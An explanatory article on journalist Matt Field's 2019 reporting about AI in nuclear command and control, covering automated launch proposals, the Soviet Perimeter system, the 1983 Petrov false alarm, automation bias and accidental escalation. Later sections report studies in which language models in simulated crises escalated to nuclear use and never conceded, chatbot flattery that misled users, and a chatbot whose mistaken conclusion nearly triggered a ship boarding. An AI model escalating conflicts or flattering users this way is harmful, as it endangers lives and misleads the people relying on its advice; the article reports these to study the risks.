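# Matt Field on military AI, nuclear command and control, and escalation risk

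## Field's reporting and how a nuclear launch decision is made

Matt Field is a journalist and associate editor at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a US magazine and website on nuclear weapons, climate change and emerging technologies. In 2019 he wrote two articles about artificial intelligence and the systems governments use to control their nuclear weapons. According to the Bulletin's *Matt Field* page, he used to produce news for Japan's public broadcaster, covering presidential campaigns, Congress and the White House. He has also written for print publications in the Midwest and on the East Coast. (He is not Matthew Field, who reports on technology for The Telegraph.) According to the Bulletin's own history, Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and University of Chicago scientists who had helped build the first atomic weapons founded it in 1945. It is best known for the Doomsday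 Clock, a symbolic clock that is set closer to midnight the closer the Bulletin's board thinks humanity is to catastrophe.

Field came to the subject as a political reporter, and most of the arguments in his articles belong to the people he quotes. But his own scepticism is plain from the first paragraph of his August 2019 article, which includes a joke about handing nuclear weapons to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

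### The two articles and their reception

That article, *Strangelove redux* (2019), appeared on 30 August. It covers an essay on the national-security website War on the Rocks by two US deterrence experts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who proposed an AI system able to detect an attack and order the response. Field took their case from the essay. For the other side, he interviewed Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies military innovation and also wrote a column for the Bulletin. He quoted a harsh 2014 verdict by Tom Nichols, a professor at the US Naval War College, on the Soviet precedent, a semiautomated launch system known as Dead Hand. He also used the author Eric Schlosser's description of a fictional precedent, the Doomsday Machine in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*.

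*As the US, China, and Russia build new nuclear weapons systems* (2019) appeared on 20 December and covered a working paper on automation and nuclear stability that Horowitz had published that month with Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green. Scharre, then a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Field that the team wanted to understand "both the potentially stabilizing and destabilizing effects" of automation. Field wrote that researchers were suddenly interested because militaries were putting more AI into their non-nuclear weapons and several countries were overhauling their nuclear arsenals at the same time.

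Horowitz appears in both articles, as the critic in August and as a co-author of the research in December, so the two articles are not independent evidence for the same worry.

Both articles also predate ChatGPT by about three years. In 2019, Field and his interviewees were mostly thinking of software that classifies sensor data or follows preset rules, not a chatbot answering questions from a president's advisers. Field later turned to biosecurity. In March 2023 he wrote about biological weapons in *Can a 1975 bioweapons ban handle today's biothreats?* (2023). In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' (2024) review of the previous year, he picked the best biosecurity stories and a colleague, Sara Goudarzi, covered AI.

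The August article got some coverage in the technology press. Victor Tangermann described the proposal for the news site Futurism in *Air Force-Affiliated Researchers Want to Let AI Launch Nukes*, and credited Field with objecting that people tend to trust machines too readily and that an AI would have almost no real data on nuclear attacks to learn from. This gives Field slightly too much credit. He makes the point about data in his own voice, but it rests on Horowitz's expert judgment, and it was Horowitz who applied automation bias (the tendency to trust an automated system over one's own judgment or contrary evidence) to nuclear command. The December article spread mainly through the institutions of the people in it. The Center for a New American Security posted its opening paragraphs, and Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, ran a short notice of Horowitz's part.

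### From detection to launch

Lowther and McGiffin were proposing to automate a process that now involves many people. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the sensors, people, procedures and links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and send orders to its nuclear forces. The American system is a patchwork of more than 200 programs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarizes a workshop the think tank held in February 2025. The process can be divided into four steps: detection, assessment, decision and the transmission of orders.

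Infrared satellites first detect a missile by the heat of its exhaust, soon after it leaves the ground. Some minutes later, once the missile has climbed above the horizon, ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain can track it. Because satellites and radars work on different physical principles, a fault or optical effect that causes a false alarm in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. The United States therefore looks for evidence from both before concluding that an attack is real.

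Military crews watch the data from these sensors, and the North American Aerospace Defense Command in Colorado assesses it. Its officers have minutes to say whether the signals are real and how confident they are that North America is under attack. They can check the sensors for faults, ask whether the pattern makes sense, and compare it with what else they know about world events that day.

If the warning holds up, senior officers bring the president into an emergency conference with military and civilian advisers. The advisers can argue, but the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons and doesn't need anyone's consent. The president chooses from options that military planners drew up long before, and a military aide always keeps the briefing materials close by. A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast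 takes much less. Detection and assessment use some of that time, and the forces need some of it to act, so common estimates leave the president ten minutes or fewer to decide.

Before transmitting a launch order, officers at the Pentagon or a backup command post confirm the president's identity with a code. They then send a short encrypted message to the crews of missile silos, submarines and bombers, who check it against their own codes. Launching the weapons also takes more than one crew member. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

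The ten minutes matter less if the country can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, an ability called second-strike capability. The United States relies chiefly on submarines for this, because an enemy would struggle to find and destroy them all at once. A president who trusts the submarines can wait to see whether the warheads are real, but one who doubts them, or is unwilling to lose the land-based missiles in their fixed silos, is under pressure to fire on a warning alone. Horowitz told Field that with a secure second strike, "you can probably absorb some of these variations in speed". This was also the main reason he thought the US government would not build what Lowther and McGiffin wanted.

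### What machines already do

Automation entered this chain long ago, mostly in its early stages. The United States already uses programs that follow rules written by people, which participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop called classic AI, for tasks such as merging data from several command centres into one early-warning picture. They thought the government was probably exploring machine learning, where software finds its own patterns in training data, but they were unsure whether it was considering generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. The 30 participants came from government, universities, think tanks and philanthropy. Because the workshop was unclassified, they could share only what they could say in public, so their account may well be incomplete.

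The participants also sorted the possible uses by risk:

| Part of the system | Use of AI | How participants saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and force management | Predicting faults, keeping track of equipment | Little risk, possibly safer than now |
| Early warning | Merging streams of sensor data by fixed rules | Low stakes |
| Communications | Verifying identities and signals | Potentially useful; more worrying with generative AI |
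| Intelligence and surveillance | Combining satellite, sensor and human reports | Potentially useful; more worrying with generative AI |
| Planning, targeting and decision support | Drawing up options, identifying targets, predicting an adversary's behaviour | Higher risk |

They reasoned that AI does best where success is easy to measure, real data exist and a person has time to check the result. Planning for nuclear war meets almost none of these conditions. Old equipment also limited the use of AI, because much of the American system was too dated in early 2025 to run modern models.

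That brake may be weakening. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nuclear security non-profit, wrote in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI was being integrated into nuclear systems without the safety frameworks to manage it. Software can also affect a launch without having launch authority. The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin see the danger at the decision step. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), they warned that current AI could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis.

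Only the low rating for early warning looks doubtful, because the best-known false alarm of the Cold War began at that stage, when a machine signaled an attack and a man had to decide whether to believe it. The rating makes sense for a program that only merges data by fixed rules.

### The false alarm of 26 September 1983

Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was the duty officer in charge of the Soviet Union's missile-launch detection system that night. The system registered five missiles coming from the United States, first one and then four more, and its computer gave the warning the highest reliability grade. In terms of the American chain, detection had happened and Petrov was responsible for assessment. His job was to tell his superiors what the signals meant, and he had no power to launch anything.

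Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. In interviews after the Soviet Union's collapse, he gave several reasons. His training had taught him to expect an American first strike with hundreds of missiles, so an attack with only five made no sense. He knew the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. The operators who watched the satellites' optical images could not see any missiles, and the ground radars did not confirm the warning. Petrov later said he had thought the odds were about even, and the matter was settled only after about 15 minutes had passed and nothing had happened. Soviet investigators traced the fault to sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the satellites had misidentified as rocket exhaust.

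After telling Petrov's story in four sentences, Field writes that whether an AI would have reached the same decision "is, at the least, uncertain." The case for his doubt is that the reasons that mattered most to Petrov were not in the satellite data. A program built to recognise a rocket's heat would have had no information about how wars start or how hastily engineers had put its sensors into service. The Soviet computer ran such a program, which gave its false alarm the highest reliability rating.

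There is a fair case against him, though, because a designer could have written down every one of Petrov's reasons beforehand. A program following the simple rule "Do not report an attack until the radars agree" would not have reported one that night. A language model of 2026 could also come up with the argument that five missiles were too few, which no software of 1983 or 2019 could have done unprompted. It is harder to know whether it would do so every time, on an alarm unlike any it had seen, so "uncertain" still seems the right word, for a somewhat different reason than in 2019.

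Comparing an AI with Petrov also makes people look more reliable than they are, because Petrov judged the warning correctly. He said that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders, and he suspected that another officer on that shift would have reported the warning to superiors as genuine.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI and nuclear weapons, said on the 35th anniversary of the incident that there was "a very good chance" of escalation to full-scale nuclear war had Petrov not called the alarm false. That is probably too strong, because officers above him would still have had to consider that the radars had detected nothing, and the Soviet leadership would still have had to give an order. But relations were about as bad as they had been in twenty years, and Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people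 aboard less than four weeks earlier. Nobody can say how those officers would have interpreted a confirmed warning with minutes to act.

On 9 November 1979, four years before Petrov's false alarm, data from a training exercise got into the live American warning computers in Colorado, and the screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Petrov's best argument would not have helped there, because the attack on the screens was as large as an officer would expect a real one to be. Officers found the mistake by checking the raw satellite and radar data, which showed no missiles.

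## The proposal to let AI order a nuclear strike

The officers who caught the false alarms of 1979 and 1983 had a few minutes to check a warning. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Lowther and McGiffin argued that American leaders may soon have too little time to check one.

Their argument starts with flight times. A Soviet bomber of the 1950s needed hours to reach the United States. A land-based missile needs about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine about 15. They expected newer weapons to arrive faster or unseen, such as Russian cruise missiles that fly low and around radars, and the Avangard, a glider that rides up on a large missile and then steers through the atmosphere at close to 20 times the speed of sound. They also cited hypersonic cruise missiles, which fly under power at about five times the speed of sound. Rich Moore, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute,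 had said one might take six minutes from launch to impact.

Within that time the government must detect the attack, decide on a response and direct its forces to carry it out. If an enemy believed that Washington couldn't do all this in time, a surprise attack might look worth the risk. Lowther and McGiffin therefore wrote that it "may be necessary" to build an AI-based system, with "predetermined response decisions", to do all three. The president would approve responses in advance for different kinds of attack, and the software would detect an attack, choose the matching response and order it.

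In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, his October 2019 reply to critics, Lowther described the proposal as a change from detect-decide-direct to decide-detect-direct. A president can decide in advance how to respond to an attack by 200 missiles, but not whether a particular warning is real. The president would therefore give up that judgment, and the software would have to make it alone.

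### How many minutes are left

If the president has about ten minutes to decide during an attack by land-based missiles, as common estimates have it, everything else takes about 20. A rough calculation shows what happens if the same steps take equally long when the missile comes from a submarine:

| | Land-based missile | Submarine-launched missile |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | about 30 minutes | about 15 minutes |
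| Detection, assessment and sending the order | about 20 minutes | about 20 minutes |
| Left for the president | about 10 minutes | none |

In *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) gives 15 to 30 minutes of warning for intercontinental attacks and only minutes for submarine-launched ones. But short warning is a decades-old problem, and Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged that American officials had lived with it and stayed confident. Their case therefore depends on newer weapons making the problem much worse.

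O'Brien (2019), an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, denied that these weapons shorten the time for a decision in *Whither Skynet?*, a rebuttal on the same website. O'Brien pointed out that a glider is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile over a long path, which gives leaders more time, and that cruise missiles that are hard to detect on radar had threatened Washington since the Cold War. Peter W. Singer (2026), who writes about technology and war, disagreed about gliders in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, an essay for the online publication AI Frontiers. He thinks they leave leaders less than ten minutes to decide, because they get much closer before sensors detect them.

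The two may be thinking of different sensors. Satellites should detect a glider's launch as early as any other missile's, so the first warning needn't come later. But the ground radars that have to confirm the warning would detect a low-flying glider late. In that case, the glider mainly leaves people less time to check the warning, which is a poor reason to remove them from the process.

The six-minute figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Moore was talking about the whole flight of one type of missile, but later in their essay Lowther and McGiffin treat six minutes as the most time a president may have to decide. At five times the speed of sound, a missile covers roughly 550 to 600 kilometres in that time, so someone would have to fire it from near the American coast. From there it could hit Washington, but it could not reach the missile silos of the northern Great Plains or find submarines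 at sea, so the main danger in this scenario is that the attack kills the people who give the orders.

### The other options, and Field's reading

Lowther and McGiffin listed three other ways out before they came to AI:

- **Stronger second-strike forces.** The United States would prepare to absorb a surprise attack and then respond, for instance by putting new missiles on roads and railways instead of in silos. The authors warned that this meant accepting many American deaths, the possible loss of the country's leaders and damage to its arsenal.
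- **Pre-emption.** Better intelligence would show when an enemy was preparing to attack, and the president would strike first. They called this "antithetical to American values" but possibly better than the destruction of American society.
- **Equal danger.** Washington would put nuclear missiles near its adversaries' borders or coasts, so that they too had little time and would want to negotiate. The authors believed that this was how the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles came about. They conceded that one refusal, from China for example, could turn the plan into a race.

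Field reported all of these. The line that Lowther and McGiffin wanted to "Give artificial intelligence control over the launch button" is his own summary, and is blunter than anything in the essay. So is his judgment that they "clearly appear to favor" the AI option. They had written that AI was no panacea, that it might ease the time problem "to a small degree", and that the choice among the options was "not our primary concern". In October Lowther complained that critics had turned the article into a straw man. He said that he and McGiffin had picked a provocative title to attract readers, and that AI was one of four possible solutions.

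Field's reading still seems right. The authors raised the automated system in their opening paragraphs, before any of the alternatives, and later published a second article in War on the Rocks titled "America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever". But he could have given more room to their doubts and to an ambiguity in the proposal. He quoted a passage in which the system itself determines the response, but not another in which AI is "best poised to assist humans" in detecting an attack and choosing among plans, which sounds more like decision support (software that recommends while a person decides).

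### What the Soviet Union built

The title refers to a Soviet system officially called Perimeter. Bruce Blair, then at the Brookings Institution, gave an early public account of it in his 1993 New York Times article *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*. He had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system, and American officials corroborated key details.

In a crisis, according to Blair, the Soviet general staff would send a radio bunker part of the codes that unlock the country's missiles. The bunker could then act alone, but only if its equipment registered that contact with the general staff had broken off and that nuclear weapons had exploded nearby. It would assemble a launch order and send it through a buried antenna to special communications rockets. These would fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the order, and the nuclear missiles below would fire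 without help from their crews. The Soviets rehearsed the sequence on 13 November 1984. A rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which took off 40 minutes after the rocket's launch and headed for a target area in Kamchatka.

Accounts differ on how much people had to do. Blair wrote that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was "totally automated". In Field's version, three officers deep in a bunker were to launch the command rockets. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), an article in *International Organization*, describes a system that passed launch authority to a lower-level official, who presumably could have refused to use it. According to *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, on the blog Russian Defense Policy, some people deny that the explosion sensors were ever part of the system.

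It is also unclear what remains of Perimeter. Viktor Yesin, a retired general and former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, said in 2018 that the system was working and "even improved". Mikhail Timoshenko, a retired colonel, wrote that it went off combat duty in June 1995. Klare (2020), in *'Skynet' Revisited*, mentions Russian media accounts that it now uses some form of AI. This evidence is too weak to support the claim that Russia has an AI system able to launch on its own.

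Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet rocket forces, and another source told Wired magazine that Perimeter's designers wanted to restrain their own side. WarfareSims quotes the passage in *Perimeter, again*. A leader who knew that retaliation was certain would feel less pressure to fire on a doubtful warning.

At the end of his article, Field stresses an important difference from Perimeter, writing sarcastically that the American system would be "better, because it wouldn't necessarily wait for a nuclear detonation". Lowther and McGiffin had written only that their system would choose a response "based on its own assessment of the inbound threat", but Field's inference is fair, since an inbound missile has not yet exploded. The sunlight that caused Petrov's false alarm couldn't have shaken the ground or raised radiation levels, so on the usual account Perimeter would not have fired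 that night even if it had been switched on. The proposed American system might have. The name "dead hand" doesn't fit the American system, because it could act while the president was alive and still trying to find out what was happening.

### Would a second strike be enough?

Horowitz replied with the second-strike argument that "you always have the ability to retaliate", however short the warning. Field then cites Lowther and McGiffin's point that a second strike means there has already been a first. They had made this point in their essay as a drawback of relying on second-strike forces, not in reply to Horowitz.

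That is true, but it is a weak argument for automation. Launching early doesn't stop missiles already in the air, so the Americans in their path die either way. A fast response might save the silo-based missiles, and it might destroy weapons the enemy had held back. But if the warning is false, an automated launch would start a nuclear war that a president could have avoided, with no loss, by waiting.

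Deterrence is Lowther and McGiffin's stronger argument, and Horowitz's reply doesn't fully answer it. Submarines that survive an attack are useless if nobody can send them an order. Lowther warned in October that both the peacetime communications network and its hardened backup might fail before the president decided. Horowitz also assumes a president who is willing to wait, but Hays notes that the United States deliberately keeps it unclear whether it would launch on warning, after the first explosions or only once the attack was over.

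There are cheaper ways to fill the gap, however. O'Brien suggested mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air, and sealed instructions for submarine captains like those British prime ministers write. The United States has also delegated the decision to people. According to Blair, from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s American commanders had authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Blair wanted to end such arrangements because they let officers launch without civilian permission, though they did require evidence that an attack had taken place.

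Horowitz's prediction about what the government would do has held up so far. When asked about the article in September 2019, Jack Shanahan, the general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, answered the proposal with "No. We do not," according to Klare. Shanahan called himself the strongest of supporters of military AI but made an exception for nuclear command.

### Threats that a machine would carry out

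Horowitz has since studied a reason a government might still want such a system. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A leader who hands the decision to a computer, which has no survival instinct, may seem more likely to go through with the threat, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car.

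Schwartz and Horowitz tested this on the British public and on members of Parliament. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO used missiles or aircraft against its troops there. Some participants read that Vladimir Putin would still make the decision. Others read that an AI system would launch automatically, and that British and American intelligence had confirmed it was switched on.

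In the first survey, of 800 people, respondents put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated. The share who strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line rose from 10.9 to 20 percent. In a second survey, of about 1,060 people and with milder wording, automation again made the threat more believable, but its effect on support for crossing the line was no longer statistically significant. The 117 members of Parliament were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line under an automated threat, yet they put the chance of a strike at about 39 percent whether or not the threat was automated. This fits poorly with the theory that people back down because they believe an automated threat more. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or thought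 that backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

In August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz's *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* presented the findings as a warning about what Russia might try and argued that NATO countries should avoid automated launch themselves. Schwartz and Horowitz recommended stronger second-strike forces, as Horowitz had in 2019. They also called for a binding international ban, although they admitted that checking compliance might be impossible.

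The findings give Lowther and McGiffin only limited support. The experiments concerned a threat to use nuclear weapons first to protect a conquest. An American promise to retaliate for a nuclear attack is already much easier to believe, so automating it would add less credibility. Respondents also learned from trusted sources that the system existed. A real government would have to convince its enemies that its system existed without showing them the code, and it would have a strong incentive to bluff.

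Singer doubts that any government would go so far. He argues that leaders don't hand over the most important decision of their lives, and that authoritarian leaders are the least likely to do so. In China, the authority to launch belongs to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the head of the Communist Party. A study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects found none for nuclear decisions. Singer also thinks armed forces have little use for AI in this role. They need it to find moving targets in a conventional war, whereas most nuclear targets are large and chosen long in advance. He also cites legal and diplomatic commitments to human control, including the one Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in 2024, but puts more weight on leaders' self-interest.

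This is persuasive for the United States and China in ordinary times. It is less persuasive for a government that expects an attack to kill its leaders, because leaders who fear they will die before they can give the order lose little by arranging it in advance. Schwartz and Horowitz think automation would tempt such states most, and the Soviet Union was one of them. According to the journalist David Hoffman, whose book the Council on Foreign Relations cites, Moscow in the early 1980s considered a version of its system in which a computer alone would give the order. By most accounts, the system it built still relied on officers in the bunker.

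## Automation bias, missing data and accidental escalation

Officers in a bunker or on a watch floor are a safeguard only if they are willing to disbelieve the machine. In his August article, Field used an experiment on pilots to question whether officers would be. The pilots told researchers that they would not trust an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence, yet they acted on one in a simulator. They also said there had been other evidence, when there had been none.

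### The false engine fire

Field doesn't name the study, but it is almost certainly *Automation Bias*, which Mosier, Skitka, Heers and colleagues published in 1998. They had 25 airline pilots fly a simulator with a computerised cockpit. During the flight a false engine fire message appeared, while the other instruments, which a real fire would have affected, stayed normal. Every pilot who got the message shut down the engine. About two-thirds of them later remembered at least one confirming sign that had never appeared.

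Mosier and colleagues also tested whether making some of the pilots accountable for their performance would make them more careful. It made no significant difference. However, pilots who came to the study already feeling responsible for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

The study had no comparison group flying without the automated aid, so it can't show how much of the error the automation caused. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick included such a group in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), which used a simpler simulated flight task. People with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse at monitoring than people with no aid. Some followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other instruments that were always right.

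The shutdown itself is weak evidence of how an officer would respond to a nuclear warning. An airliner can fly on its remaining engine, and a real fire can kill everyone on board, so a pilot who acts on a doubtful warning is making a fairly minor mistake. A nuclear launch on a false warning would be far worse, and an officer who knows that may be slower to believe the screen. The false memories are more worrying. An officer with the same problem might tell a superior that the radars had confirmed the attack, and the superior would have no reason to doubt it. But the pilots described their decisions after the flight, and it is less clear that such a memory would form within the few minutes of a missile warning.

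Horowitz told Field in an interview that, in nuclear command, "the Petrov of the future doesn't use his judgment". He also said there might be no such officer. Horowitz (2026) explained the second possibility more fully in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article for the Texas National Security Review. He wrote that a government that trusted its warning software completely might cut the number of watch officers or remove them from the process. It would make that staffing decision in peacetime.

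### Training for an attack that has never happened

Horowitz told Field that an early-warning algorithm built with machine learning would be "relying entirely on simulated data", because no country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles. A simulation contains only the attacks and faults its designers thought of. The engineers who built the Soviet satellites in use in 1983 had not prepared them for sunlight on high clouds, and they would probably have left it out of a simulation too.

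"Entirely" is a little too strong. Governments have decades of sensor recordings from missile tests, space launches and conventional wars, so software can learn from real data what a rocket's exhaust looks like. They also have many recordings of nothing happening, which are useful for measuring false alarms. But they have no recording of a large nuclear attack in which the attacker was trying to blind or fool the sensors, and better software can't supply one. Horowitz adds that an adversary or a third party might hack such an algorithm or feed it false signals.

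People can therefore only estimate, not measure, how often a warning system would catch a real attack. Even a good estimate is easy to misread because attacks are so rare.

### What one alarm is worth

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that on any given occasion the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000,000. The warning system detects 99 percent of real attacks, and it gives a false alarm on 1 in every 10,000 occasions when there is no attack. Over 100 million occasions, this is what would happen:

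| | Attack under way | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Occasions | 100 | 99,999,900 |
| First system gives an alarm | 99 | about 10,000 |
| A second, independent system also gives an alarm | about 98 | about 1 |

After the first alarm, the chance of a real attack is 99 out of roughly 10,100, or about 1 percent. The system is right 99.99 percent of the time when there is no attack, yet nearly all its alarms are false. If a second system with the same error rates also sounds an alarm, the chance rises to about 99 percent.

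The second step depends on the two systems being independent. If they share a fault, as they would if someone loaded an exercise into the computer that feeds them both, the second alarm adds very little evidence.

The same is true of people. If an officer always agrees with the first system, the chance of a real attack stays at about 1 percent however confidently he confirms the alarm. Occasional deference is almost as bad. If the officer is as accurate as the second system but defers to the first system one time in ten, he confirms about 1,000 of the 10,000 false alarms, and an alarm he has confirmed has only about a 9 percent chance of being real. If he defers one time in a hundred, that chance is still only about 50 percent.

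A crisis also changes the calculation, because an attack is more likely to begin with. If the chance of an attack was 1 in 1,000 before the alarm, a single alarm raises it to about 91 percent. An officer who takes a warning more seriously during a war scare is therefore reasoning correctly, provided 1 in 1,000 is the right starting figure. That figure comes from someone's reading of the political situation, since no sensor can supply it, and a mistaken reading makes a false alarm far more dangerous.

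### The December article and machine speed

Field's December 2019 article in the Bulletin moved from a single warning to the wider effects of automation. Field described *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, a working paper by Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, as a comprehensive analysis of the automation already in nuclear command and of what could go wrong if countries adopted riskier kinds. Five days later, the Jerusalem Post covered the article in *Scientists warn AI control of nukes could lead to 'Terminator-style' war* (2019). The newspaper said that the article and other recent publications suggested Russia might already be building AI into Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo, so that the torpedo could operate by itself. It also credited the Bulletin with reporting that the United States and China were considering more AI in their nuclear programmes.

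The working paper was less pessimistic than that headline. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green thought that many uses of automation, done properly, could make nuclear operations more reliable, reduce accidents and give leaders more time in a crisis. For example, software that spots a failing sensor prevents some false alarms, and software that combines data faster gives officers more time to examine the result. Automation bias can cancel the benefit of that extra time, though, if officers trust the result without checking it.

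They looked for risks in three places. The first was command and control, where they expected countries to accept dangerous forms of automation mainly when those countries feared losing their second-strike capability. The second was uncrewed delivery vehicles, such as the Poseidon torpedo. Unlike a ballistic missile, which follows a path its operators have set, a torpedo crossing an ocean travels for much longer, mostly out of contact, and has to steer itself. It also has no crew to turn back or notice that an order makes no sense, as a bomber crew could.

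The third was conventional war. If one side's drones and missile defences react in seconds, the other side has to let its own machines react as fast or lose. Suppose that two navies have armed drone boats in the same strait, and one boat's software mistakes a sudden turn for an attack and fires. The other side's boats fire back. Boats have been sunk before an admiral hears of it, and neither government can be sure that the other didn't intend it. Although none of these machines has access to nuclear weapons, a government that is losing such a fight may put its nuclear forces on alert, which its enemy could mistake for preparation to strike.

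The first step in that chain has already happened. In March and April 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen, after the batteries' computers had classified the aircraft as missiles. Both aircraft belonged to the same coalition as the batteries, so the errors led only to inquiries. The later steps are speculation, and a reasonable argument against them is that governments have often chosen to treat a shoot-down as an accident when they didn't want a war.

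### Has the evidence improved since 2019?

In the spring of 2026 Horowitz still thought there was too little evidence to assess empirically how AI affects nuclear stability. But he added a theory of when automation bias should be worst. Early in a technology's life, people tend to think it works better than it does, and they stop looking for errors. Later the technology may work better than people think, and they trust it too little. The danger would then be greatest soon after a military adopts a new tool, and it would shrink as users learned its faults. He also allowed that the known risks could make governments more cautious about adopting AI for early warning.

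This works well for tools that people use every day and whose accuracy they can check. Officers get hardly any such practice with early warning systems, because they never face a real attack. They may learn how the software behaves when there is no attack and still not know how much to trust it during one.

Research on chatbots suggests that the automation bias found in pilots in 1998 persists. Defense One (2026) described work from January 2026 by researchers at the Wharton business school, who found that people using language models spent less and less time checking the answers. The users relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper from February found that chatbots' flattery gave users false confidence and kept them within their existing biases. A chatbot's answer can shift towards what an analyst already suspects,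 a problem the 1998 pilots did not have because an engine-fire message does not change with what the pilot hopes to see.

### Language models in simulated crises

When Field wrote, nobody could ask a general-purpose AI what it would do in a nuclear crisis. In *Shall we play a game?*, Kenneth Payne (2026), a professor of strategy at King's College London, set the language models GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) and Gemini (Google) against one another as leaders of fictional nuclear powers. They played 21 games and produced about 760,000 words of reasoning. On each turn, a model had to reflect on the situation, forecast its opponent's move and act. It could announce one thing and do another, and it had a memory of earlier turns.

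At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). Threats of strategic nuclear strikes came up in 16 games (76 percent). Large strikes on cities were much rarer, with a couple by accident and one on purpose. When one model used a tactical weapon, its opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

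In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was reliably restrained, and its opponents learned to exploit this. In games with a deadline, it sometimes launched a sudden and devastating nuclear attack. This difference may be the most useful result, but averages hide it. Gemini forecast the usual restraint in one game with a deadline and lost shortly afterwards. Real nuclear crises have deadlines, so an official who had used a model like this for months, and always found it moderate, might make the same mistake as Gemini.

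Two specialists in wargaming, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, thought many people had misread the study. They wrote in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that wargames exist to show how people think under pressure, so treating games between language models as a substitute is a "category error". Such games provide data about the models. Panda and Reddie praised Payne's design and noted that he had been more careful than the headline writers who covered his work.

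Panda and Reddie were not surprised that the models escalated. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and there is much less writing on how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, since deterrence depends on it, and voice their doubts in private. A model trained on public text would learn from the threats but not the doubts. Panda and Reddie consider this explanation plausible but unproven. It would be a new form of Horowitz's data problem, because there is no record of a nuclear war to learn from and the model learns instead from what people have written about one.

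Their criticism is right about human crises, but it is a weaker objection to the worry about decision support, because the model's own tendencies matter when a general asks it for options. Payne similarly says that nobody is giving ChatGPT the nuclear codes, but that models are starting to advise human strategists. The bigger limitation of his games is that the models made every decision themselves, so the results don't show whether a person who read the same advice would follow it. The chatbot research above gives only a rough idea of that.

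### The Chinese ship

Something close to that test happened by accident in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. A false report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An AI chatbot had supplied the report's main conclusion. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

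An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo, according to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, which commanders accepted as they would any other. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials checked the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and stopped the operation. CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

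The analyst missed the error, and everyone who passed the report on made it look better supported without checking it. The familiar format made this worse because readers couldn't tell that the central claim came from a chatbot. No one checked the claim independently until someone went back to the sources, as American officers had done in 1979.

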